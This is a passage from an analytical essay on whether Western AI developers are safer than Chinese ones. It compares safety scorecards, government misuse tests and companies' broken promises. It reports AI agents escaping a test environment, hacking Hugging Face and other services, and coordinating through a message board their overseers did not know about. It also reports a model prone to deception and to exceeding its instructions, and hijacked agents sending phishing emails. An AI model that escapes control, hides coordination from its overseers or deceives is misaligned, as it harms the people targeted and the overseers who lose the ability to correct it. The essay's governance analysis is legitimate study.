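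Amodei's proposal for legislation, like the RSP, separates what the industry should do from what Anthropic will do on its own. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

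## How widely safety practice varies, and how Chinese developers compare

The cases so far measure Western companies against their own promises. They don't show whether a Chinese developer would have been more careful, because Chinese developers have made fewer promises that outsiders can check. The closest thing to a common scale for the two groups is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The fourth edition came out in July 2026.

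### How the index works

The index grades nine companies. Five are American (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), one is French (Mistral) and three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu). The institute chose them mainly for the strength of their models, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

The institute's staff gathered company documents, test results, press reports and questionnaire answers up to 3 June, and sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts on AI research and governance then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

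| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
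| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Current harms" covers safety benchmarks and damage that products have already done. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers graded the companies against fixed standards, not against one another, so all nine could have done well.

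### Where the Western companies differ most

Governance separates the Western companies most, with Anthropic at B and both xAI and Mistral at F. This domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of staff who report problems. Protecting those staff matters because the public learned from OpenAI employees that the GPT-4o tests were hurried and that the superalignment team was short of chips. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies.

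In risk assessment, the three leaders all received a C+, while xAI received a D- and Mistral an F. None of the leaders had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship model that the index examined. Almost none had let independent reviewers check its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model, and that testing finished only after a period of wide internal use.

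The Western companies differ least on existential safety, because all of them do badly. The reviewers called the best efforts "entirely inadequate", and six of the nine companies failed.

Meta, in fourth place, has better written policies than practices. The panel praised its framework for modelling how an attack might unfold, but thought its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate and noted that Meta does not disclose its thresholds. Meta now tests its models more, and its leaders have taken the risks of advanced AI more seriously since a change of management. But it received a D- for current harms. A reviewer cited its poor record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding, and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. The panel also faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

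Mistral came last, with an F in five of the six domains. It has no safety framework and did not answer the questionnaire, its models did poorly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced models. Mistral's models are not among the strongest, so it has had less reason to test for the worst dangers. Still, it works under the strictest AI law of any company in the index, the EU's AI Act, though the European Commission could not enforce the relevant duties until August 2026.

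A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given xAI a score of 1.23 and ranked it above Meta. By July 2026 xAI's score had fallen by almost half, the only large change among the seven companies graded in both editions. Anthropic gained 0.02 and the other five gained between 0.10 and 0.26, but changes that small mean little because the indicators and the panel had also changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July results as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

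### Which owner, and which rival

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. The gap of 0.80 is a little less than one letter grade and supports the view that Western developers take more care on average. But the highest-scoring Western company, Anthropic, is 2.33 points above the lowest, Mistral, a difference nearly three times the gap between the averages. xAI and Mistral both score below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Western company scores higher in 13 of the 18 pairs of one Western and one Chinese company.

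The Western average also depends heavily on three companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, while Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, practically the same as the Chinese average. Mistral could be left out because most people who make the safer-hands claim have American companies in mind. That would raise the Western average to 1.78 and widen the gap with the Chinese companies to 1.04.

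The relevant comparison is between the company that has a model and the particular rival that might overtake that company or obtain its technology, rather than between the average Western developer and the average Chinese one. The next table shows how much the score would change in some of these cases.

| Company in the lead | Company that replaces it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | −0.38 |
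| Anthropic | Z.ai | −1.78 |
| Anthropic | xAI | −2.01 |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | −2.19 |
| Meta | Z.ai | −0.44 |
| xAI | DeepSeek | −0.18 |
| xAI | Z.ai | +0.23 |
| Mistral | Alibaba Cloud | +0.54 |

By the index's grades, the loss of care would be greater if Anthropic lost its lead to xAI than if it lost it to Z.ai, which scores slightly higher than xAI. Another panel might reverse some differences this small, but no reasonable change to the grades would bring xAI near Anthropic.

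DeepSeek is the Chinese company that American officials cite most often, and it has the lowest score of the three. But its model was not among the ten strongest when the institute chose the companies in April, and the institute kept DeepSeek in the index because of the company's long-term investment. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 was better at hacking than Z.ai's best model in July, is not in the index.

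The index also doesn't cover anyone who might steal model weights. A foreign intelligence service that copied them would not be bound by DeepSeek's safety practices, so the case for guarding the weights doesn't depend on how Chinese companies score.

### What the grades reward

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies publish, so it has trouble telling a careless company from a secretive one. It has separate indicators for whether a company answered its questionnaire, signed the EU's Code of Practice, reports to a G7 scheme on AI governance, and endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Chinese companies have less reason to join the EU and G7 schemes, and endorsing the statement depends as much on a company's opinions as on its care. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the questionnaire.

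This bias probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The Western lead is about 1.05 points in information sharing and 1.5 in risk assessment, though these figures are rough because they are converted from letter grades that each cover a range. Dropping information sharing would leave the average lead almost unchanged. However, the grades for risk assessment, frameworks and governance also depend on published documents, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would fail those too.

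The Western lead disappears in the current harms domain, which depends least on what companies report about themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C-, above Meta, xAI and Mistral. On the same rough conversion, the Chinese companies average about 1.4 points and the Western ones 1.2, a difference too small to put either group ahead. The reviewers thought Alibaba did better on benchmarks than they expected and was open about its models' tendency to misbehave. xAI's F followed reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and fake nude pictures.

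This result may make the Chinese companies look better than they are. American courts and newspapers expose the harm that American products do, and the reviewers marked several companies down for cases they learned about that way. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for example, have no reported incidents of retaliation against whistleblowers, which could mean that nothing happened or that nobody could report it.

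The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, so a reader cannot tell whether their disagreements were about facts or priorities. How companies protect their model weights matters a great deal for the safer-hands claim, but they disclose it so rarely that the index does not measure it.

### Other scorecards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of 16 signatories had kept its promises, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta and Amazon scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

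On protecting model weights, eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, and none scored above two thirds. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits its other numbers, since eleven zeros, two scores of one third and three of two thirds average 17%. A low score doesn't prove bad security, because companies shouldn't publish the details of their defences. But only Anthropic described a programme for catching threats from its own staff, and describing one wouldn't help a thief.

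The study's high scores for keeping promises have to be read with care. Many companies received full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they made no such products. Because the study left out press reports and leaks, OpenAI ranked first in a period that included the hurried GPT-4o tests and the collapse of its Superalignment team, though it did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

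The Seoul commitments allow a cruder comparison that includes China. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eight signatories without a safety framework for severe risks, including 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So ten of the thirteen Western signatories had kept their promise to publish one, along with two of the four from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the three from China.

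The difference is clear, but the Chinese group is very small, and having a framework doesn't mean it is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A company that copied the strongest provision from each of its peers would have reached 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to a demanding standard.

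They scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "may consider". This put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whose framework leaves more to the company's discretion, whereas the index put Google well ahead. AI Lab Watch, which also rates research and testing, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Whether Meta looks as careful as Google therefore depends on how much weight written promises are given.

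G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the ratings, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. SaferAI scored Anthropic before the February 2026 rewrite.

METR's December 2025 comparison recorded which of nine elements each company's framework contained, such as thresholds, conditions for halting development and a testing schedule, without judging quality. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting development, plans for drawing out a model's full abilities and a testing schedule. Cohere had four.

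| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | White House pledges kept, end of 2024 | Framework rating, 2025 | METR's nine elements, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83.3% | 33% | 9 |
| Google | 2.01 | 76.7% | 20% | 9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 66.7% | 21% | 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Not a signatory | 16% | 6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not a signatory | No framework | No framework |
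| Z.ai | 0.88 | Not a signatory | No framework | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Not a signatory | No framework | No framework |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not a signatory | No framework | No framework |

All four measures put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, and the three that cover xAI put it well below them. The measures are less independent than they look. Each rewards written commitments or published evidence, so their agreement shows which companies best document their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also used SaferAI's list of criteria and some of its evidence when they graded frameworks.

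### Tests of the models themselves

Testers can also set the documents aside and measure how easily a model helps someone do harm. The starkest result is in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. CAISI, the US testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

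The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the centre to test the models, so the administration wanted a result of this kind. But slanted testing alone can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. A developer can't put its own filters around a model that other people run, but one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has public weights. If the 8% is an average of all four, gpt-oss must have done much better than DeepSeek's model, since a score of 94% for gpt-oss would have raised the average above 23%.

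Later Chinese models did better in some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that July, describes a model with mixed safeguards:

- It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- None of 31 public attacks managed to hijack an agent built on it, though it gave way to custom attacks sooner than the closed American models did.
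- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.
- It never refused when testers asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws, a task that can be legitimate, on any of ten attempts.

The CAISI comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai. The centre tested the American models as customers get them, with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai's service may have. But anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals, so a determined person could get at least as much from it as the centre did.

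*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The model was also much less capable than its American rivals. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. For now, the models with weaker safeguards are also less capable, which limits the harm they can do. A Chinese developer that caught up without improving its safeguards would be considerably more dangerous.

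The three misuse tests are stronger evidence than the index's grades for current harms that the leading American developers take more care than Chinese ones. None of the tests included Grok or a Mistral model, so they don't show that the Western companies at the bottom of the index are safer than Z.ai.

### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers work under more binding rules than American ones, but the rules are mostly about something else. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must register a public model that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing it. To pass, the company has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and respects individual rights. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in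 China*, set out how these duties have grown:

- A national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 categories of risk to test for. It is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute notes that regulators use it to judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules.
- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.
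- Official guidance from September 2025 acknowledges that AI could spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. It does not bind anyone.

Penalties are heavier in China than under California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. A Chinese company can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend its service or revoke its licence. Chinese developers also need approval to release a model, which California does not require.

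But none of China's binding rules explicitly covers the most severe risks of advanced AI or sets out how companies should assess them. A model could pass its Chinese security assessment and still give detailed help with a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues accept that the current rules mainly cover content and ordinary security. They want Beijing to require safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic abilities, and to build these into the system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics.

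The Chinese government can act quickly when it sees a danger. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important data, and they soon restricted its use in state enterprises and government agencies.

The index's reviewers attributed the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. They described Z.ai's reliance on government guidance for the gravest risks as "complete passivity", which is a fair criticism of a company that builds powerful models. The safety of a Chinese model therefore depends a good deal on what Beijing decides to require, while the safety of an American one has depended mostly on the company. The Future of Life Institute thinks it unclear whether an American company's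 voluntary promise is more reliable than a draft standard that a Chinese company expects to become law.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments arranged by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. An updated version in July 2025, which five more companies signed, added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither version includes thresholds or a promise to stop, so a signatory would struggle to break them the way xAI broke its limit on dishonesty.

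Z.ai, as Zhipu, signed the stronger text in Seoul but did not publish the framework it promised. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed it. Z.ai is therefore the only one of the three to have broken such a promise, although it scores highest of them and the reviewers consider it the most open.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, published the most thorough Chinese framework in July 2025, written with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" beyond which a developer might have to restrict a model or stop working on it, with separate thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory intended it as an example for commercial developers, but Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published frameworks of their own.

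Concordia surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results from their risk evaluations. Some of the others may have run tests and kept the results private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack and copy themselves, but has not released the findings. Google also asked the public to trust tests it had not yet published, but it released a report after 34 days.

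## What the cases have in common and how far they count against the claim

Ten lapses by Western developers stand out. The table lists them roughly in order of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Case | Kind of lapse | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its compute for superalignment, 2023–24 | Not met for the team; purpose later widened | Anonymous staff in two investigations, Leike's public statement, OpenAI's letter to senators | The pledge covered the whole company, and OpenAI will keep it |
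| OpenAI: GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Hurried, though within the written rules | Anonymous staff and an unnamed OpenAI representative's admission | OpenAI "didn't cut corners" |
| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models, 2025 | Not met, then rewritten | A newspaper report and OpenAI's safety reports | No standard required them |
| Google: Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2026 | Interpreted away | Google's changing statements and its next model card | The old tests applied; later, Google had run new ones |
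| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Interpreted away | OpenAI's framework and system card | The wording was ambiguous |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Late, and vague about outside testers | Dated documents and Google's statements | The release was experimental, and Google was meeting its commitments |
| xAI: framework and Grok 4 report, 2025 | Late | Dated documents | None about the report, though an adviser said xAI had run tests |
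| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Rewritten | Both versions | The new methods are better, and other policies cover persuasion |
| Anthropic: pause commitment, 2026 | Rewritten | Both versions and the policy lead's account | Pausing alone might not make the world safer |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Not met | xAI's own limit and its own score | The model was for coding |

The evidence in the last seven cases is the companies' own documents and statements, so the two sides seldom dispute what happened. They disagree about what the promise meant or whether changing it was reasonable. None of the companies conceded that it had broken a promise.

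### Companies as their own judges

In every case the company decided whether it had complied. It had usually written the rule as well, and where governments had published the text, as in Seoul, the company decided how to interpret it. Gallagher sorts the failures into evading, ignoring and changing the rules, and blames all three on this self-regulation. She does not think the people involved are negligent.

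Competition was the main motive. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference and GPT-5.3-Codex while it was trying to win back its lead in coding. Google wanted Gemini 2.5 Pro out "asap", and Anthropic explicitly cited its rivals. xAI's late framework, though, looks like plain neglect, which is also easier when no outsider is checking.

In July 2024, as Gallagher recalls, the AI policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They based this on how companies fund AI development, not on anyone's character. Training a leading model costs billions, which only large investors and data centre owners can provide, and they will not pay for a model that the company might shelve for the public good. So even a company founded for the sake of safety has to chase profit like any other to stay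 among the leaders.

Hermle and Leicht's forecast has held up well for promises. Nineteen months later Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, and its chief scientist gave much the same reason. The forecast has been less accurate about conduct. In 2026 Anthropic kept a strong model off the open market for four months, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release, though both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Hermle and Leicht did expect companies to show restraint where they feared liability, so their forecast may account for some of this. Even so, the companies' written commitments have been a poor guide to when they would hold back.

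### How serious the lapses are

The best-documented lapses are not the most dangerous. xAI indisputably breached its honesty limit, but with a modest coding model. Google's delay did no known harm. OpenAI tested GPT-4o only briefly, but the model was almost certainly too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Three other cases matter more because they removed protections meant for much stronger models. Anthropic gave up its promise not to train a model it could not yet make safe. OpenAI gave too few resources to a team working on a problem that it thought might lead to human extinction. OpenAI also decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards the company's framework required against a model misbehaving inside the company.

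That last decision has the closest link to actual damage. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four services that OpenAI has not named. For months beforehand, the agents had cooperated by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools.

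The cases are only loosely linked, since GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of the two models OpenAI has named in the attack. But in both, OpenAI had judged how much protection it needed against its own models, and in July it turned out to have too little.

### How critics get from the lapses to the claim

Tomás B. (2025) asked the question bluntly in a LessWrong post that April, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can do. CCP and USG are the Chinese Communist Party and the US government.) Most of the replies were about power and values, but some were about care. One commenter denied that Chinese laboratories are unusually secretive, because leading laboratories publish little wherever they are, and would agree only that they were "equally opaque".

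In 2026 another contributor to the forum built a fuller argument from the companies' conduct, in roughly these steps:

1. American companies ignored a 2023 open letter asking them to stop training stronger models for six months, and Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause.
2. China's government has refused Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, although both slow its own companies down.
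3. A party preoccupied with keeping power has a selfish but strong reason to fear an AI that nobody can control.
4. So if the main danger is an AI that escapes control, a Chinese lead might not be much worse than an American one.

The writer conceded that American researchers put more time and care into safety, and thought China was too far behind in chips to win anyway. Both points are sensible. The second step is the weakest, because China refused the chips to build up its own chip industry. Its willingness to slow AI down for the sake of factories and jobs shows that it doesn't put speed above everything, but not that it would slow down for safety.

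Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disputes the claim on different grounds. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he rejects the argument that China must not be the first to build AI that improves itself. He says each American company believes it must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally. He also rejects this belief, which can be true of at most one company.

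### What the lapses do to each premise

The safer-hands claim is true only if Western developers are more careful than rivals or thieves, they stay careful under commercial pressure, and the difference is large enough to matter.

The lapses prove very little about how Western companies compare with their rivals. They show that Western companies fall short of their own promises, not that they are less safe than Chinese companies. On average, the Chinese companies score worse on the AI Safety Index, and a common jailbreak defeated DeepSeek's models far more often than American ones. For broken promises to count against Western companies in this comparison, a critic would need a Chinese developer that had kept a promise requiring sacrifice. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but did not even publish the safety framework they required. The lapses are also no evidence about whether Western companies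 are safer than thieves.

The cases are direct evidence on whether Western developers stay careful under pressure, and on that point they seriously weaken the claim. But a list of lapses leaves out the promises that companies kept. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both put their stronger safeguards against biological weapons in place when their frameworks called for them. In both cases the danger was specific and the remedy was a filter that engineers could finish building. The promises that failed most seriously were open-ended. Nobody could tell Anthropic how long a pause would last, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided how many chips the superalignment team would get or when. Western developers seem to stay careful when they know in advance how much they will have to give up, and in the most dangerous situations they probably won't know.

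The cases count most against how much safer Western developers are supposed to be. Aschenbrenner's version of the claim depends on a leader using its lead to do safety work. According to its researchers, OpenAI did little of this while it led in 2023. Anthropic's delays in 2026 suggest that some developers do use their time this way, but only for a few weeks at a time, far less than the six months Aschenbrenner thought a leader might need. Because Western developers' advantage in care shrinks as competition intensifies, it is a weak reason to intensify competition.

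### How much one lapse should change

An example with invented numbers shows how far a lapse should lower anyone's opinion of a company. Suppose that careful companies break 40% of the promises that require a sacrifice, and careless ones break 80%. A reader thinks a certain company is equally likely to be either, and then it breaks such a promise. Out of 50 careful companies and 50 careless ones, 20 careful and 40 careless companies would have broken it. Since 20 of those 60 are careful, the chance that this company is careful has fallen from 50% to 33%.

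Now suppose the companies are secretive, and only a tenth of their lapses ever become known. Then 2 of the 50 careful companies and 4 of the 50 careless ones would have had a known lapse. Of the 94 with clean records, 48, or 51%, would be careful, so a clean record at a secretive company is almost no evidence that it is careful.

| What the public sees | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|
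| Nothing yet | 50% |
| An open company breaks one promise | 33% |
| An open company keeps one promise | 75% |
| An open company breaks three promises and keeps two | 53% |
| A secretive company has no known lapse | 51% |

The fourth row treats the five promises as independent, which makes the calculation look more reliable than it is, because one bad decision can break several promises. But it shows why a critic who counts only the three failures gets the wrong answer, 11%.

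The table's figures, 51% for a secretive company and 33% for an open one, assume that the reader began with the same opinion of both, so they don't show that the secretive company is better. If the misuse tests and the missing frameworks had already put the secretive company at 20% and the open one at 60%, the same evidence would leave them at 21% and 43%.

The result also depends on careful companies lapsing much less often than careless ones. If Hermle and Leicht are right that money pushes everyone the same way, careful companies might break 70% of their costly promises, and a lapse would lower the reader's estimate only from 50% to 47%. So the more a critic blames competition, the less anyone can learn from a lapse about the company that committed it. This is a good defence of the people involved but not of the claim, because a company that breaks 70% of its costly promises isn't providing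 much care under pressure, whatever its intentions.

### Replies on behalf of the companies

Defenders can point out that a company that makes no promises cannot break any. This is a strong reason not to rank a company that broke a promise below a rival that never made one, but it is a poor excuse for the lapse, because the companies gained from promising. OpenAI's compute pledge helped it keep researchers, and in 2025 the company offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government while asking for relief from state laws. Lawmakers who accept promises in place of rules need to know how often companies keep them.

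Another reply is that Western lapses become public. In the LessWrong thread that Tomás B. started, Erich Grunewald argued that the world would be less likely to learn of warning signs and reckless decisions if China's government controlled AI development. He also thought that courts, voters, non-profits and a free press would restrain an American project more. Jackson Wagner asked whether workers at any Chinese laboratory had resigned in protest over safety, as several had at OpenAI. Later evidence supports them over the commenter who thought both sides equally opaque. Concordia found that ten of thirteen Chinese developers had published no results from their risk evaluations, while the companies' own publications revealed most of the Western lapses.

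Exposure has also changed behaviour at least once. After the lawmakers' letter, Google named its testers and began publishing its main model cards on the day of release. But OpenAI has faced press reports, senators' questions and a former team leader's public complaint about the compute pledge, and has still not published a figure. Much of the openness is voluntary. xAI made its breach visible by publishing a number, which it later removed. Whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody inside knows, so nobody at OpenAI could have warned the public about the agents' message board, which nobody there had noticed.

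Anthropic's defenders say that a company that openly revises a policy has not broken a commitment. That is a fair judgement of its honesty, but someone who relied on the old pause commitment to stop a dangerous training run is no better protected because Anthropic withdrew it openly. The announcement does give governments some warning that they will have to impose restraints themselves.

The strongest reply is that law is replacing promises. During the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that such commitments are a better starting point than they look, but that stronger measures would soon be necessary. He has proved partly right, since the laws in California and New York require companies to have and follow the kind of framework they first wrote voluntarily.

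However, the laws leave the companies to write the text, and Gallagher finds three gaps. Minimum standards are rare or weak, no independent body verifies compliance, and nothing stops a company from weakening an inconvenient commitment. She contrasts this with American accounting, where a non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards for listed companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, with governments setting the outcomes and licensed private bodies competing to work out how to achieve them. On 20 March 2026, the White House instead recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for frameworks or independent checks.

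If better laws do arrive, they will support the different claim that Western AI is safer because Western governments made it so. Chinese AI could become safer in the same way if Beijing extended its licensing system to catastrophic risks.

### OpenAI's pause and its cancelled model

The best evidence for the companies comes from the second half of 2026. According to Forlini, OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training was the first time it had paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also slowed work on Astra because its own framework required it to. With Astra, OpenAI reached its own threshold and largely kept its rule.

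eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the pause was narrower than the word implies, and it was soon over. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The release came only 27 days after the first warning about the Critical level, although OpenAI had tightened its security and strengthened the model's refusals in between. In OpenAI's tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

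The circumstances also weaken it as a test of care under pressure. OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, and politicians and journalists were demanding explanations. OpenAI told reporters that the hack had made its new safeguards more urgent but that they were not a direct reaction to it. Either way, public opinion for once favored keeping the promise.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. No outsider is known to have demanded the cancellation.

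Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but argues that a private company should not be the one deciding. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI judged Astra 6.1 well, but it was judging its own model, as it was when it interpreted the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex. The cancellation also probably cost OpenAI less than it sounds, since the company was already selling Astra and a model that deceives its users is a bad product.

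### Support for slowing down, with conditions

The companies have also begun to call for general restraint. In June Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of its code. One of its co-founders wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In July staff at four companies asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By late September Altman and Amodei were both warning the UN Security Council. This was a large change for Amodei, who had written in January that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable".

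All the companies support stopping only if their rivals, including Chinese ones, stop too. A company gives up nothing by making this offer until somebody accepts it, so the offer is weak evidence of care. It still counts for something, because companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would currently risk antitrust prosecution. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks engineers could build the technical means for such an agreement but that political will and legal cover are missing. A company could show that its offer is sincere by lobbying for that legal cover.

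The offers fit poorly with the safer-hands claim, because a company convinced that the world is safe as long as careful Western developers lead would have little reason to want those developers to stop.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

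Coxon's charge is general, and he did not accuse either company of breaking a particular promise. It carries weight because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who had called xAI's missing report reckless a year earlier, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

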